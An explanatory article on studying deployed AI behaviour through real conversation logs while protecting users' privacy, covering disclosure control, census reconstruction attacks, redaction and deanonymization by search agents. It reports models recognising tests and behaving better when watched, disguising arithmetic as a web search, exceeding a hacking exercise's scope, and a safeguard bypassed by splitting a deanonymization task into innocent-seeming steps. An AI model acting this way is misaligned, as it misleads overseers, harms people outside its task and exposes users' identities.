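# Privacy-preserving methods for studying how deployed AI behaves with real users

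## What real conversations can reveal about a model and about its users

Privacy-preserving analysis of AI conversations studies how AI models behave with real users while limiting what anyone can learn about those users. It draws on the logs of deployed models (those already in use), which contain the messages people typed and the replies they got. Providers (the companies that run the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) hold these logs, which grow by millions of messages a day.

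Little data on real conversations with AI models is public. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced Anthropic's tool of that name for summarising conversations in aggregate, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in 2026. The paper gives four reasons for the scarcity: users share sensitive personal and business information in their chats, reviewing chats is repetitive and sometimes distressing, usage data can show competitors who a provider's customers are, and human reviewers could read only a tiny fraction of the total. A provider could avoid these problems by relying on pre-release tests instead of studying its logs, so the case for studying real use depends on how much those tests miss.

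### What tests before release miss

Most of the behaviours at issue are ordinary failures of conversation. A model may flatter users by agreeing with whatever they think, which researchers call sycophancy. It may go along with a delusion and help elaborate it. It may refuse a harmless request because the wording resembles a harmful one, or give real help to someone who means harm. Such help can be hard to spot from a single conversation. Tamkin and colleagues found a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to mass-produce search-engine spam, and no single conversation would have shown that the accounts were coordinated.

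Models that work as agents, taking actions through software tools, can also exceed their instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. These runs show that the behaviour exists, but not how often it occurs in everyday use, because the testers had deliberately left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

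Tests are weakest at measuring how often a behaviour occurs, partly because a small sample can miss rare behaviours entirely. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* random ones is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and tracked, among other things, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents the step as a search. With GPT-5.4 the rate was 35.2 per 100,000. At that rate, a thousand everyday prompts would have only about a 30% chance of producing a case. Ten thousand would almost certainly contain at least one, but testers would have to be looking for it, and they had no reason to before GPT-5.1 first did this.

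Test designers get round rarity by choosing prompts likely to cause trouble. That works for finding failures and badly distorts their frequency. OpenAI's own set of difficult prompts, which it collects from past conversations that went wrong, correctly predicted whether a type of forbidden content would become more or less common after a release in 54% of cases, hardly better than a coin toss. (The figure covers only types whose frequency changed by at least half.)

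Long, emotional conversations are also hard to test because each reply depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier replies. A user's false belief can harden over dozens of turns even when the model does nothing worse than sympathise. A tester who grades one answer to one message will miss this. Recreating the exchange would require a convincing imitation of a distressed person who reacts to what the model writes.

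Another problem is that models can recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from every kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. The clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. This experiment measured recognition only when the model was asked to classify transcripts. Unprompted, GPT-5.2 discussed the oversight process in its written reasoning in 62 to 76% of samples from tests of misaligned behaviour, and in 0.12% of real conversations.

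Newer models are more likely to notice that they may be being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

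The evidence is mixed on whether models behave the same in tests and in real use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that took a couple of days and that its author calls very tentative. Adding one line telling the model that its task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but had little effect on the previous version (57% to 53%). This suggests that tests make the model look better behaved than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports the reverse at OpenAI, where all six models studied handled warnings and restrictions less well in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a wrong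 description shifted results in the opposite direction from a right one. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, since the line in the first experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured. In any case, a test can make a model look better or worse than it is in real use, and the test alone can't show which has happened.

The best fix so far, deployment simulation (Williams and colleagues), itself relies on private conversations. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 mistook these simulated exchanges for tests about as rarely as it did real ones, and the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Because it regenerates only one reply at a time, it can miss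 what happens as user and model adapt to each other, though early trials with several turns did not improve the forecasts. It also estimated the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 at 1.7 per 100,000, a twentieth of the true rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives one case in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate the method can be expected to measure.

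Outside researchers have less to work with than labs, which usually cannot share real conversations with academics or safety organisations, as OpenAI acknowledged on its alignment blog. The most informative evidence therefore stays with the companies being studied. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat missed the real rates measured later by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's private data. That accuracy is usable, but the data is becoming dated and includes only users who agreed to have their chats published.

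### What a conversation exposes

AI providers keep conversation logs for longer than many users probably assume. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) compared providers' terms as of September 2025. Anthropic kept consumer chats for five years unless the user opted out of training, and for up to ten years if the user had clicked thumbs up or down. Google's default for its Gemini assistant was 18 months. In May 2025, a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer conversations, including those users had deleted. Stored conversations can also leak, as when public links exposed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's assistant, Grok.

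A user might write that she is 58, teaches music in a small town that she names, and believes that fasting is curing her lymphoma. Her age, town and occupation are quasi-identifiers, details that identify nobody alone but can single a person out in combination. The town may well have only one 58-year-old music teacher, so these details could identify her even though her message contains no direct identifier, which is a detail that identifies a person by itself, such as a name, email address or phone number. Conversations are full of quasi-identifiers because people explain their circumstances to get useful answers. They also describe other people, such as a husband or a patient, who may never have used the service.

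Language models can infer traits such as age and location from text that looks innocuous, so a list of risky fields cannot cover every privacy risk. Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have neglected this kind of inference. They classified 1,322 papers on AI privacy from the past decade and found that less than 8% dealt with it or with two other threats (leaks through agents and the compiling of scattered public facts).

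Disclosure means learning something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation from released data. In identity disclosure, a reader works out whose record they are seeing, as when a colleague reads the fasting conversation and recognises it as the music teacher's. In attribute disclosure, a reader learns a fact about someone, and can do so without finding any record. If a published summary stated that every music teacher from that town in the data had asked about cancer, a neighbour who knew the teacher was in the data would learn of her illness without seeing her conversation.

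Disclosing information about a small group can do harm even if no individual can be identified. If a summary revealed that the staff of one small firm kept asking about insolvency, it could alarm the firm's creditors, whoever had typed the questions. Tamkin and colleagues therefore treat as private anything that could identify a small group of people or a particular organisation, and give a village of 100 and a business of 15 as examples.

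### Three conversations in one cell

Suppose a provider samples 250,000 conversations and finds that the assistant endorsed a user's false belief about an illness in 500 of them (0.2%). Researchers want to know whether this happens more often in some places than others, so they break the 500 down by language and region. One combination of language and region has only 3 conversations.

The total of 500 is solid evidence about the model and reveals almost nothing about any individual user. If the sample is random, chance alone would move the total by about 44 either way (the usual 95% range), which puts the true rate between 0.18 and 0.22%. The count of 3 is much weaker evidence about the model but could reveal more about individuals. Its 95% range runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which is too wide to show whether the assistant does worse in that language, and the 3 cases come from very few people,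 perhaps only one person who came back three times.

How much the cell reveals depends on the rest of the table and on what the reader already knows. Someone whose cousin lives in the region, writes in that language and has a tumour may guess that the cousin is among the 3. If the table also shows that the sample contained only 3 conversations from that cell, the guess becomes a certainty for anyone known to be in the sample, because the assistant endorsed a false belief about an illness in all 3. Sampling gives some protection, since few readers will know whose chats the provider drew.

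### Input privacy, output privacy and utility

Much of the confusion about protective methods comes from mixing up two kinds of protection. Input privacy protects the raw conversations from whoever runs the analysis, while output privacy limits what a reader can work out about them from the released results.

A method can provide input privacy without output privacy, or the reverse. If a sealed computer that no employee can look into counts the 250,000 conversations and prints the exact table, input privacy is excellent, but readers can see the cell of 3. If an analyst reads all 250,000 conversations, names included, and publishes only the figure 0.2%, readers learn nothing about any user, but the analyst learns a great deal about all of them. An assurance that no human reads the chats therefore concerns input privacy, which matters to someone worried about a curious employee or a stolen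 database, while a promise to publish only aggregates concerns output privacy, which matters to someone worried about a relative with the published table. Deployment simulation includes a measure for each, since OpenAI strips identifying details before the analysis begins and reports only overall rates.

Privacy protection reduces utility, which is how well the protected result still answers the research question. The loss depends on the question as well as the data. If the provider deletes the cell of 3, the overall rate is unaffected, but the evidence on that language is gone, and a failure specific to a language with few users would show up in small cells like this one. If the provider instead adds or subtracts a random number of up to 5 in every cell, an entry of 500 changes by at most 1%, but the 3 may become 8 or a negative number. Choices about whose data to use also limit what a study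 can show. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so their rates describe only the remaining traffic.

Statistical offices have long withheld, merged or blurred small cells in the tables they publish about people. Redaction removes names and other identifying details from the text so that researchers can read the conversations themselves. Tools such as Clio use a language model to read every conversation and release only descriptions and counts of sizeable groups. Differential privacy adds calibrated noise to results, and the parameter ε limits how much one record or one person can change the probability of any result. A secure enclave runs the analysis in isolated hardware whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Synthetic conversations resemble real ones in chosen respects and can replace them. Supervised access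 lets outside researchers investigate their own questions using the real records, while the provider controls what they may see and take away.

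## What statistical offices learned about tables that leak

In the 1990s, the agency that insured Massachusetts state employees gave researchers copies of their hospital records. It had deleted the names but left each patient's ZIP code (postal code), birth date and sex. The governor, William Weld, assured the public that this protected patients. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, where Weld lived, which gave the same three details next to names and addresses. Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, reports that six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three in his ZIP code, which was enough to pick out his hospital record.

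This is a linkage attack, in which the attacker joins two files on the quasi-identifiers they share to connect names in one with sensitive information in the other. Cambridge's list held 54,805 voters, 12% of whom had a birth date that no one else on the list shared. But the list covered only registered voters, so an unregistered man with the same three details could in principle have been the patient. Whether an attacker can tell a true match from a plausible one later became a central issue in a dispute over the US census.

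Sweeney's remedy was *k*-anonymity. A release is *k*-anonymous if each person's information cannot be distinguished from that of at least *k* − 1 others in the release. Publishers usually achieve this by making the quasi-identifiers less precise. For example, they might replace a birth date with an age band and a town with a county, then delete the few records that are still too distinctive. The 58-year-old music teacher who believes that fasting is curing her lymphoma might be listed as a woman aged 55 to 59 who works in education in the county.

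Suppose five women in the data fit that description and all five asked about cancer. The release is 5-anonymous, so the teacher's neighbour can't tell which conversation is hers, but can still learn that she asked about cancer. So *k*-anonymity limits identity disclosure but can fail to prevent attribute disclosure. Later definitions require a variety of sensitive values within each group, which helps less when the values are closely related, such as five kinds of cancer. All of these definitions also depend on the publisher guessing correctly which details outsiders already know.

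### Hiding one cell

A table of counts looks safer than a file of records because it has no row for any individual. The 500 conversations in which an assistant endorsed a false belief about an illness might break down like this, with 3 of them in language B and the Centre region:

| | North | Centre | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 120 | 95 | 60 | 275 |
| Language B | 48 | 3 | 34 | 85 |
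| Language C | 52 | 47 | 41 | 140 |
| Total | 220 | 145 | 135 | 500 |

Blanking out only the 3 would not hide it, because anyone can compute 85 − 48 − 34 = 3 from the row or 145 − 95 − 47 = 3 from the column. Statistical offices call this primary suppression, and they commonly use a minimum frequency rule to decide which cells need it. That rule is one of several in Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, guidance from Ireland's Central Statistics Office.

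The provider therefore has to hide more cells, so that every row and column with a gap has at least two. This is secondary suppression. The cheapest choice in this table is a rectangle of four:

| | North | Centre | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 120 | 95 | 60 | 275 |
| Language B | 48 | hidden | hidden | 85 |
| Language C | 52 | hidden | hidden | 140 |
| Total | 220 | 145 | 135 | 500 |

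If *x* is the original small cell, the totals now show only that its neighbour in the row is 37 − *x*, the cell below it is 50 − *x*, and the last one is 38 + *x*. Since no count can be negative, *x* could be anything from 0 to 37.

That range shrinks if the provider has announced that it hides counts from 1 to 4. At least one of the four hidden cells must then be that small, and the two in the bottom row are too large. So *x* is either 1 to 4 or 33 to 36, and a reader who knows that few people in the Centre use language B will pick the lower range.

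To protect 3 conversations, the provider has withheld cells containing 125 of the 500. It has also lost the evidence on language C in two regions, where nothing was sensitive. In a table of nine cells, it is easy to find the set of extra cells that withholds the least information. In a large table, where many totals link the cells, this requires specialised optimisation software, as *Statistical disclosure control in tabular data* explains.

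Small counts can hurt people even when nobody is trying to identify them. sdcTools' *Frequency tables*, part of a handbook on disclosure control, describes people who recognise themselves in a cell with a count of 1 and discover that they are rarer than they knew. A reader can also effectively reduce a larger count to 1 by subtracting other available figures from it.

### Two safe releases that are unsafe together

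A provider might publish the full table in March and an updated version in April, recomputed from the same sample after one user has deleted her account. The cell for language C in the Centre falls from 47 to 46, though both counts are far above any usual minimum. If nothing else in the sample changed, a husband who knows that his wife deleted her account learns that the assistant endorsed a false belief she held about an illness.

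Differencing exposes one person's data by subtracting one published total from another. It works on any two groups that differ by one person, such as all accounts and all accounts opened before a certain date, if only one person opened an account on or after that date. Checking each release separately can't catch this, so the publisher has to compare every new figure with everything it has already published from the same records, including figures that other teams released for other reasons.

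Rounding helps only partly. Rounding to the nearest 5 hides the difference between 47 and 46, since both become 45. But if the deleted conversation had come from the cell of 48, the published figure would have dropped from 50 to 45, and the husband would have learned just as much as he did without rounding. Rounded totals can also reveal information. The 3 becomes a 5, which could stand for anything from 3 to 7, but the rounded row (50, 5, 35, total 85) rules out 7. Some offices round up or down at random, which removes the fixed cutoff between 47 and 48.

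Record swapping changes the data before anyone makes the tables. The US Census Bureau used it for the censuses of 1990, 2000 and 2010, swapping the locations of some households with those of similar households nearby. Totals for any area that contains both homes stay the same. Someone who finds a unique record in a small area can't be sure that it describes the family living there.

### Too many answers, too accurate

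In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved a limit that applies to any combination of these fixes. If a publisher answers too many questions about a database too accurately, an attacker can rebuild almost all of it, even if the answers contain small errors.

In the simplest version of the argument, *n* people each have a yes-or-no secret, and an attacker can ask how many people in any chosen group have a yes. Each answer may be wrong by up to *E*. The attacker goes through every possible assignment of yeses and noes and discards those that differ from at least one answer by more than *E*. The true assignment remains, but false ones may too. The people whom a remaining assignment wrongly marks as yes have a true count of 0, so the answer for that group was at most *E*. The assignment's count for the group, which is the group's size, must be within *E* of that answer, so the group has at most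 2*E* members. The same reasoning applies to the people wrongly marked as no, so any remaining assignment has at most 4*E* mistakes.

With 1,000 people and answers off by up to 5, the attacker gets at least 980 secrets right. Asking about every possible group would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions, too many to ask. But Dinur and Nissim also gave a fast attack that uses random groups. It needs a number of questions that grows only slightly faster than *n*, and it works as long as the errors stay well below √*n*, which is about 32 for 1,000 people.

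A publisher can give a few precise answers or many rough ones, but the theorem rules out giving many precise ones. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, this discovery led directly to the definition of differential privacy.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The U.S. Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 count of 308.7 million people, or nearly 500 per person. Many of them describe single census blocks, the smallest areas the Bureau uses, and a block can have just one resident. The Bureau had treated tables as inherently safer than individual records. It released records only as a 10% sample, for areas of at least 100,000 people, but it published tables for individual blocks with no protection beyond record swapping and aggregation.

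*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Census Bureau tested that assumption on its own tables. The team used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables, or about 5 billion statistics, and tried to recover every person's census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not).

The records for the smallest blocks can be reconstructed without a computer. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table lists the resident as White, another as a man aged 25 to 29, and a third as not Hispanic. Combined, they give a full record that no single table contains. For larger blocks, the team turned every published count into an equation about the unknown records and used optimisation software to search for a set of people that satisfied all the equations. For one block of 16 people in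 Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set satisfies them all. It includes just one man aged 67 to 69, so anyone who knows a man of that age there can learn his race.

A reconstruction that fits the published tables proves little if many others also fit. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that the number of possible reconstructions was practically infinite and that each would assign different identities. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating, for each block, the largest share of records on which any two reconstructions could differ. That share is zero in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, and at most 20.1% across the whole country. The calculation uses only public data, so an attacker could repeat it to learn which blocks have only one possible reconstruction. When the team left out two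 of the 34 sets of tables, the number of people in such blocks fell by 14.3 million, which gives an idea of how much each extra table can reveal.

This certainty applies only to ages in 38 bands (single years up to 21, then mostly groups of three to five years) and to the records after swapping, which may differ from what people wrote on their forms. So the team also compared the rebuilt records with the original responses. All five facts matched for 46.6% of people when age had to be exact, and for 91.9% when it only had to be in the right band.

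The rebuilt records have no names, so the team matched them by block, sex and age to commercial databases from around 2010 that listed names, addresses, sex and birth dates. This gave 166.1 million candidate matches, of which 68.5 million (41.2%) were correct in every respect, including race and ethnicity. The team then tried a much better outside file, made from the census's own identities, sexes and ages. This gave 267.8 million candidate matches, of which 77.9% were correct.

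### Would guessing do as well?

A reconstruction's success rate is informative only when compared with chance. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, argued that the Bureau had never checked how many matches chance would produce. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, then drew new random age-sex combinations and found that 52.6% matched someone in the block. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be correct in 77.8% of cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the 46.48% that the Bureau was then reporting for exact age.

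Ruggles and Van Riper also found it suspicious that the Bureau's match rate was three times higher in large blocks than in small ones, since reconstruction should work best where there are few people. And when the Bureau swapped half of all households in an early test, the match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%. They took this as a sign that most matches had been due to chance.

Abowd and colleagues replied that the simulation overcounts matches. If a block has one 34-year-old woman, thirty random guesses of "woman, 34" all count as correct. The Bureau's procedure removes each real person from the pool after one match, so only one of the thirty would count.

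The match rate in small blocks is low because block tables give most adult ages only in bands, so picking the exact year is largely guesswork, as Ruggles and Van Riper themselves suspected. With banded ages, the rebuilt records for blocks of fewer than ten people match the true responses 74.0% of the time. The Bureau's own swapped file matches them at the same rate, which suggests that swapping caused nearly all of the remaining errors. The published version of the swapping test also differs from the early one. In it, moving half of all homes cut agreement from 91.9% to 62.6% with banded ages and from 46.6% to 32.7% with exact ages, larger drops than if the matches had been pure luck.

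The critics were right about the national success rate, however. With the commercial databases, guessing the most common race and ethnicity in each block gets 45.9% of candidates right, compared with 41.2% for the reconstruction. Guessing works well because neighbours tend to resemble each other. Abowd and colleagues give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, which was 96.7% White in 2020. Anyone can guess a resident's race with that much confidence, whether or not she returned her census form. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) calls this kind of guess a "non-attack" because census data is supposed to allow it.

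The Bureau's reply relies on that distinction. It counts an inference about a person as a breach only if an attacker could not have made it without that person's own answers in the tables. The people to check are therefore those who differ from their neighbours. Abowd and colleagues identified 908,000 people in the commercial databases who belonged to a minority in their block, were the only person there of their sex and age band, and lived in a block with only one possible reconstruction.

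| How the attacker gets race and ethnicity | Candidate matches | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the 2010 tables | 587,000 | 95.4% |
| Most common answer in the block | 649,000 | 3.3% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's answers | 649,000 | 20.9% |
| Reconstruction after swapping 5% of homes | 723,000 | 98.2% |
| Reconstruction after swapping 50% of homes | 485,000 | 76.4% |
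| Reconstruction after the noise used in 2020 | 193,000 | 21.7% |

The 3.3% is no surprise, since the group consists of people for whom the commonest answer is wrong. The proportional guess is the fairer comparison, and reconstruction beats it by more than 70 points. (The 5% swap does worse than the Bureau's real swapping in 2010 because it did not concentrate on small blocks.)

This settles whether the tables leaked, but not how much the leak matters. Ruggles and Van Riper also argued that age, sex and race are hardly secret, and that no intruder would go to that trouble to learn them. Abowd and colleagues answered that the same method could expose whether a couple was in a same-sex marriage, whether a child was adopted, or whether a household had more people than its lease allowed. Exposing those facts would be more worrying, but the experiment did not try to recover them.

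The older remedies would have made the data much less useful. Even without secondary suppression, the suppression rules of the 1980 census would have removed up to 87.7% of the block tables that states need to draw voting districts. Swapping half of all homes made most statistics far less accurate than the noise the Bureau adopted for 2020 did, and the attack still correctly inferred race and ethnicity for about 371,000 of the 908,000 exposed people.

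The Bureau lost this choice on June 4, 2026, when the US Department of Commerce, its parent department, banned "noise infusion" from all its statistical products. The order, which Desfontaines reproduces in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, makes coarsening the preferred method and suppression a last resort. The ban covers swapping as well as the 2020 system, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). The stated aim is accuracy, and critics had long complained that noise distorts figures for small places.

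So far the order's main effect has been less published data. One-year results from the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large household survey, are on hold indefinitely, according to *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), a briefing by APDU, an association of data users that opposes the order. Bureau officials conceded at a conference in August that they would have to stop publishing some data they had released in the past, Talking Points Memo reported in *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

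### From tables to groups of conversations

A provider that reports its conversation logs by topic, language, country and week publishes overlapping tables. Even if every figure meets the aggregation threshold, the minimum size a group needs before release, a reader may be able to subtract one figure from another to get the count for a smaller group, as with census tables. A census counts each person once, but one user can have many conversations, so requiring a minimum number of conversations protects users less than requiring a minimum number of accounts.

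The weakness of *k*-anonymity matters even more for tools such as Clio, which group conversations by similar content. Anyone who learns that a particular person is in a cluster also learns what its description reveals about them. A group like the five women who all asked about cancer arises in a table by chance, but a clustering system creates such groups by design. Protection therefore depends on readers being unable to tell who is in a cluster. Sampling helps because an attacker can't assume that a particular person is in the data, as they usually could with a census.

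The reconstruction attack itself does not transfer so directly to conversations. It worked because the census has a short, fixed list of attributes. Two sexes, 38 age bands, 63 combinations of race, and two ethnicities make 9,576 possible kinds of person per block, and every published count is an exact sum over them. Free text has no such list, so an attacker can't set up equations to solve for someone's conversation. But if a provider counts conversations by fixed category, the attacker can recover the category labels, such as "false belief about an illness", without recovering any of the text.

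A statistical office can check *k*-anonymity because it knows every column in its file, but a provider can't list everything in a conversation that might identify the writer, such as a choir, a rare breed of dog or the date of an operation. Nearly every long conversation is also unique. An attacker may not need a commercial database, since a relative already knows about the choir and the dog. Ruggles and Van Riper's argument that the facts at stake are hardly secret would be hard to make about someone's cancer.

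A written summary can reveal details about one person that a count can't. For example, a summary of 40 conversations could mention a music teacher who is fasting, and grouping her conversation with 39 others would then not hide her.

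## Removing identifying details and releasing the conversations

A provider can also release the conversations themselves instead of a summary, after removing the details that identify people, so that anyone can read them. If a provider reports only that its assistant endorsed a false belief about an illness in 500 conversations, outsiders have to trust whoever applied that label. If they can read the conversations, they may find that in some of the 500 the assistant was only summarising an article the user had pasted in. They can also look for failures the provider never thought to count.

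### From patterns to rewriting

Suppose the music teacher asks the assistant to draft an email to her oncologist. She gives her email address, age, and job, and names the doctor and the town. She also says that her choir is singing a requiem the week after her scan and that fasting is curing her lymphoma.

Pattern matching, the simplest kind of redaction, looks for strings with a fixed shape, such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers. It is fast, and anyone can inspect the rules. Here it would catch only the email address, and it could miss that too if she had written "at" instead of "@". It also deletes harmless strings with the same shape, such as an order number that looks like a phone number.

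Name recognition software uses a trained model to find the names of people, places and organisations, then replaces them with placeholders. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, is a common choice. It would probably remove the names of the doctor and the town, but "music teacher", the requiem and the lymphoma would stay because they are not names.

In model-based rewriting, a language model rephrases the text so that it no longer points to anyone. It might change the teacher to a woman in her fifties who works in education, and leave out the choir. The model can do this in a single pass from one instruction. A more thorough version uses two models. One guesses the writer's age, occupation and other details, the other rewrites whatever revealed them, and they repeat this until the guesses fail.

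The loop protects only the attributes on its list, and a standard list doesn't include details such as choirs. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) addresses this with a tool called AURA. It first uses a model with web search to list the risky details in each text, then runs the loop to find the passages that need changing. It drafts several replacements for only those passages and picks the version that leaks least, breaking ties by choosing the one that loses the least meaning.

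Even a perfect rewrite would have to keep the fasting and the lymphoma for the conversation to be useful in studying false beliefs about illness, and those are also the facts the teacher would least want a neighbour to read.

### Two public collections

Researchers have released two collections of about a million conversations each. Zhao, Ren and colleagues built WildChat by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their chats recorded and published. Each record includes the user's country and state and a scrambled version of their internet address, so readers can link conversations from the same address. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues collected LMSYS-Chat-1M from about 210,000 internet addresses, on websites where visitors could try and compare 25 models for free. Both teams removed identifying details automatically and made the text downloadable. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li,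 2026) describes removing names this way as standard practice for such releases.

The redaction missed a lot of personal information. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues reported identifying information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. People doing these tasks tend to paste in whole documents, which may be about someone else. The team also found detailed accounts of sexual preferences and drug use, which name detectors are not designed to flag.

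Brigham and colleagues (2024) found journalists in WildChat who had pasted in private correspondence with sources, and matched ChatGPT's drafts for them to published articles. A published article names its outlet and often its author, so a match undoes the redaction. The matches also show how journalists really used the drafts, which a table of topics would not have shown.

### What a model can infer from the rest

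Researchers can also ask users to download and share their own chat histories, a method called data donation. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used it to test how much a model can infer about people after their statements about themselves have been removed. In February 2026, the researchers paid volunteers on the crowdwork site Clickworker for their complete ChatGPT histories. The analysis covers 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan whose age, gender and country the researchers knew from a survey and the site's records.

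The team had Llama-3.3-70B, a model that anyone can download, read the messages and drop those in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then guessed each user's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages and gave a short reason. It did this twenty times per attribute, starting with the first 5% of a user's history and ending with all of it. The results for full histories were:

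| Group | Users | Share the model identified correctly | Share of these guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% | 79% |
| Women | 360 | 50% | 76% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% | 60% |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 51% | 53% |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 35% | 36% |
| Aged 45 and over | 59 | 0% | 0% |
| India | 456 | 95% | 88% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% | 98% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% | 99% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% | 98% |

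These rates imply that the model got the country right for about 81% of users, the gender for 76% and the age bracket for 52%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 43%, 66% and 40%, so the model did much better than that for country and modestly better for gender and age. The paper's measure, a weighted F1 score that combines the last two columns, is 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. When the model settled on the right gender or country, it usually needed only the first 5% of the messages, but for age it typically needed the first 70%.

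People who fit the model's stereotypes were the most exposed. In its written reasons, the model treated questions about Linux, software or finance as signs that the user was a man, and it misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men. It also treated fluent English as a sign that the user was American, and current interests as a sign that the user was young. When it named a country outside the four, it chose the United States or Britain in 113 of 124 cases. A wrong guess can still hurt someone if an advertiser or lender acts on it, even though it doesn't reveal the truth about them.

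The country result may be weaker evidence of inference than it seems. The filter looked for statements about the user, so a question about bus times in Lagos could pass. The paper's introduction says the team also removed named entities, but its methods section says they used name recognition only on English messages, for a separate count of disclosures. If place names stayed in, part of the 81% reflects incomplete redaction. Brazilians were also easy to place because they wrote in Portuguese, which redaction doesn't change. Zaman and Garimella have, understandably, not released the conversations, so outsiders can't check what text the model was given.

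The separate count covered all 1.24 million messages that users had donated, before any filtering. The model found personal information in 34.5% of them, most often about work or education, habits, and mood. That figure is probably too high, because the model was instructed to assume that whatever users ask about concerns them. Only 1.5% of the flagged messages were mainly about age and 0.3% about gender, so deleting such statements removes little of what people reveal.

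For 212 of the Indian users, the model also guessed religion, education, income and vote. It guessed education and vote better from ChatGPT histories than from the same people's Google and YouTube histories, but it guessed religion worse. It guessed income best from Google searches.

### From a description to a name

Knowing someone's gender and country is far from enough to identify them, but models that can search the web have made it easier to identify people from limited details. The best evidence comes from 1,250 interview transcripts that Anthropic published in December 2025 after redacting some details. In the interviews, an AI interviewer asked professionals, 125 of them scientists, how they used AI.

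Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had a model pick out the 24 scientists who seemed to mention published work, then had a search agent look for each publication. Li confirmed six matches by comparing them with the transcripts by hand. Some of the six were theses, which have one author, and the others narrowed the scientist's identity to a team. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. The models' safeguards did not prevent this, because Li split the job into steps that each looked like an ordinary literature search.

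In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. Their agent named 11 and abstained on the rest, and the team judged nine of the names correct. Wen and Li then tried to identify the participants in all 1,250 interviews and counted 43 matches (3.4%). In nearly all of these, the same person came up in at least three of four runs. No participant has publicly confirmed a match, and a model can repeat the same wrong answer across runs, so these match counts are estimates.

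When Li reported the problem, Anthropic answered that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Participants may have understood the terms differently, since the interviewer had assured those in the general workforce group that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them. Some of the scientists had criticised collaborators or described uses of AI that might break a journal's rules.

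Interviews like these are easier to trace than most chats, because the interviewer asked scientists to walk through a recent project. But long histories of ordinary writing can also identify people. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers from summaries of their posts, and gave the summaries to a search agent. It named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly. People who try to stay anonymous would be harder to find than these users, who had not hidden their identities.

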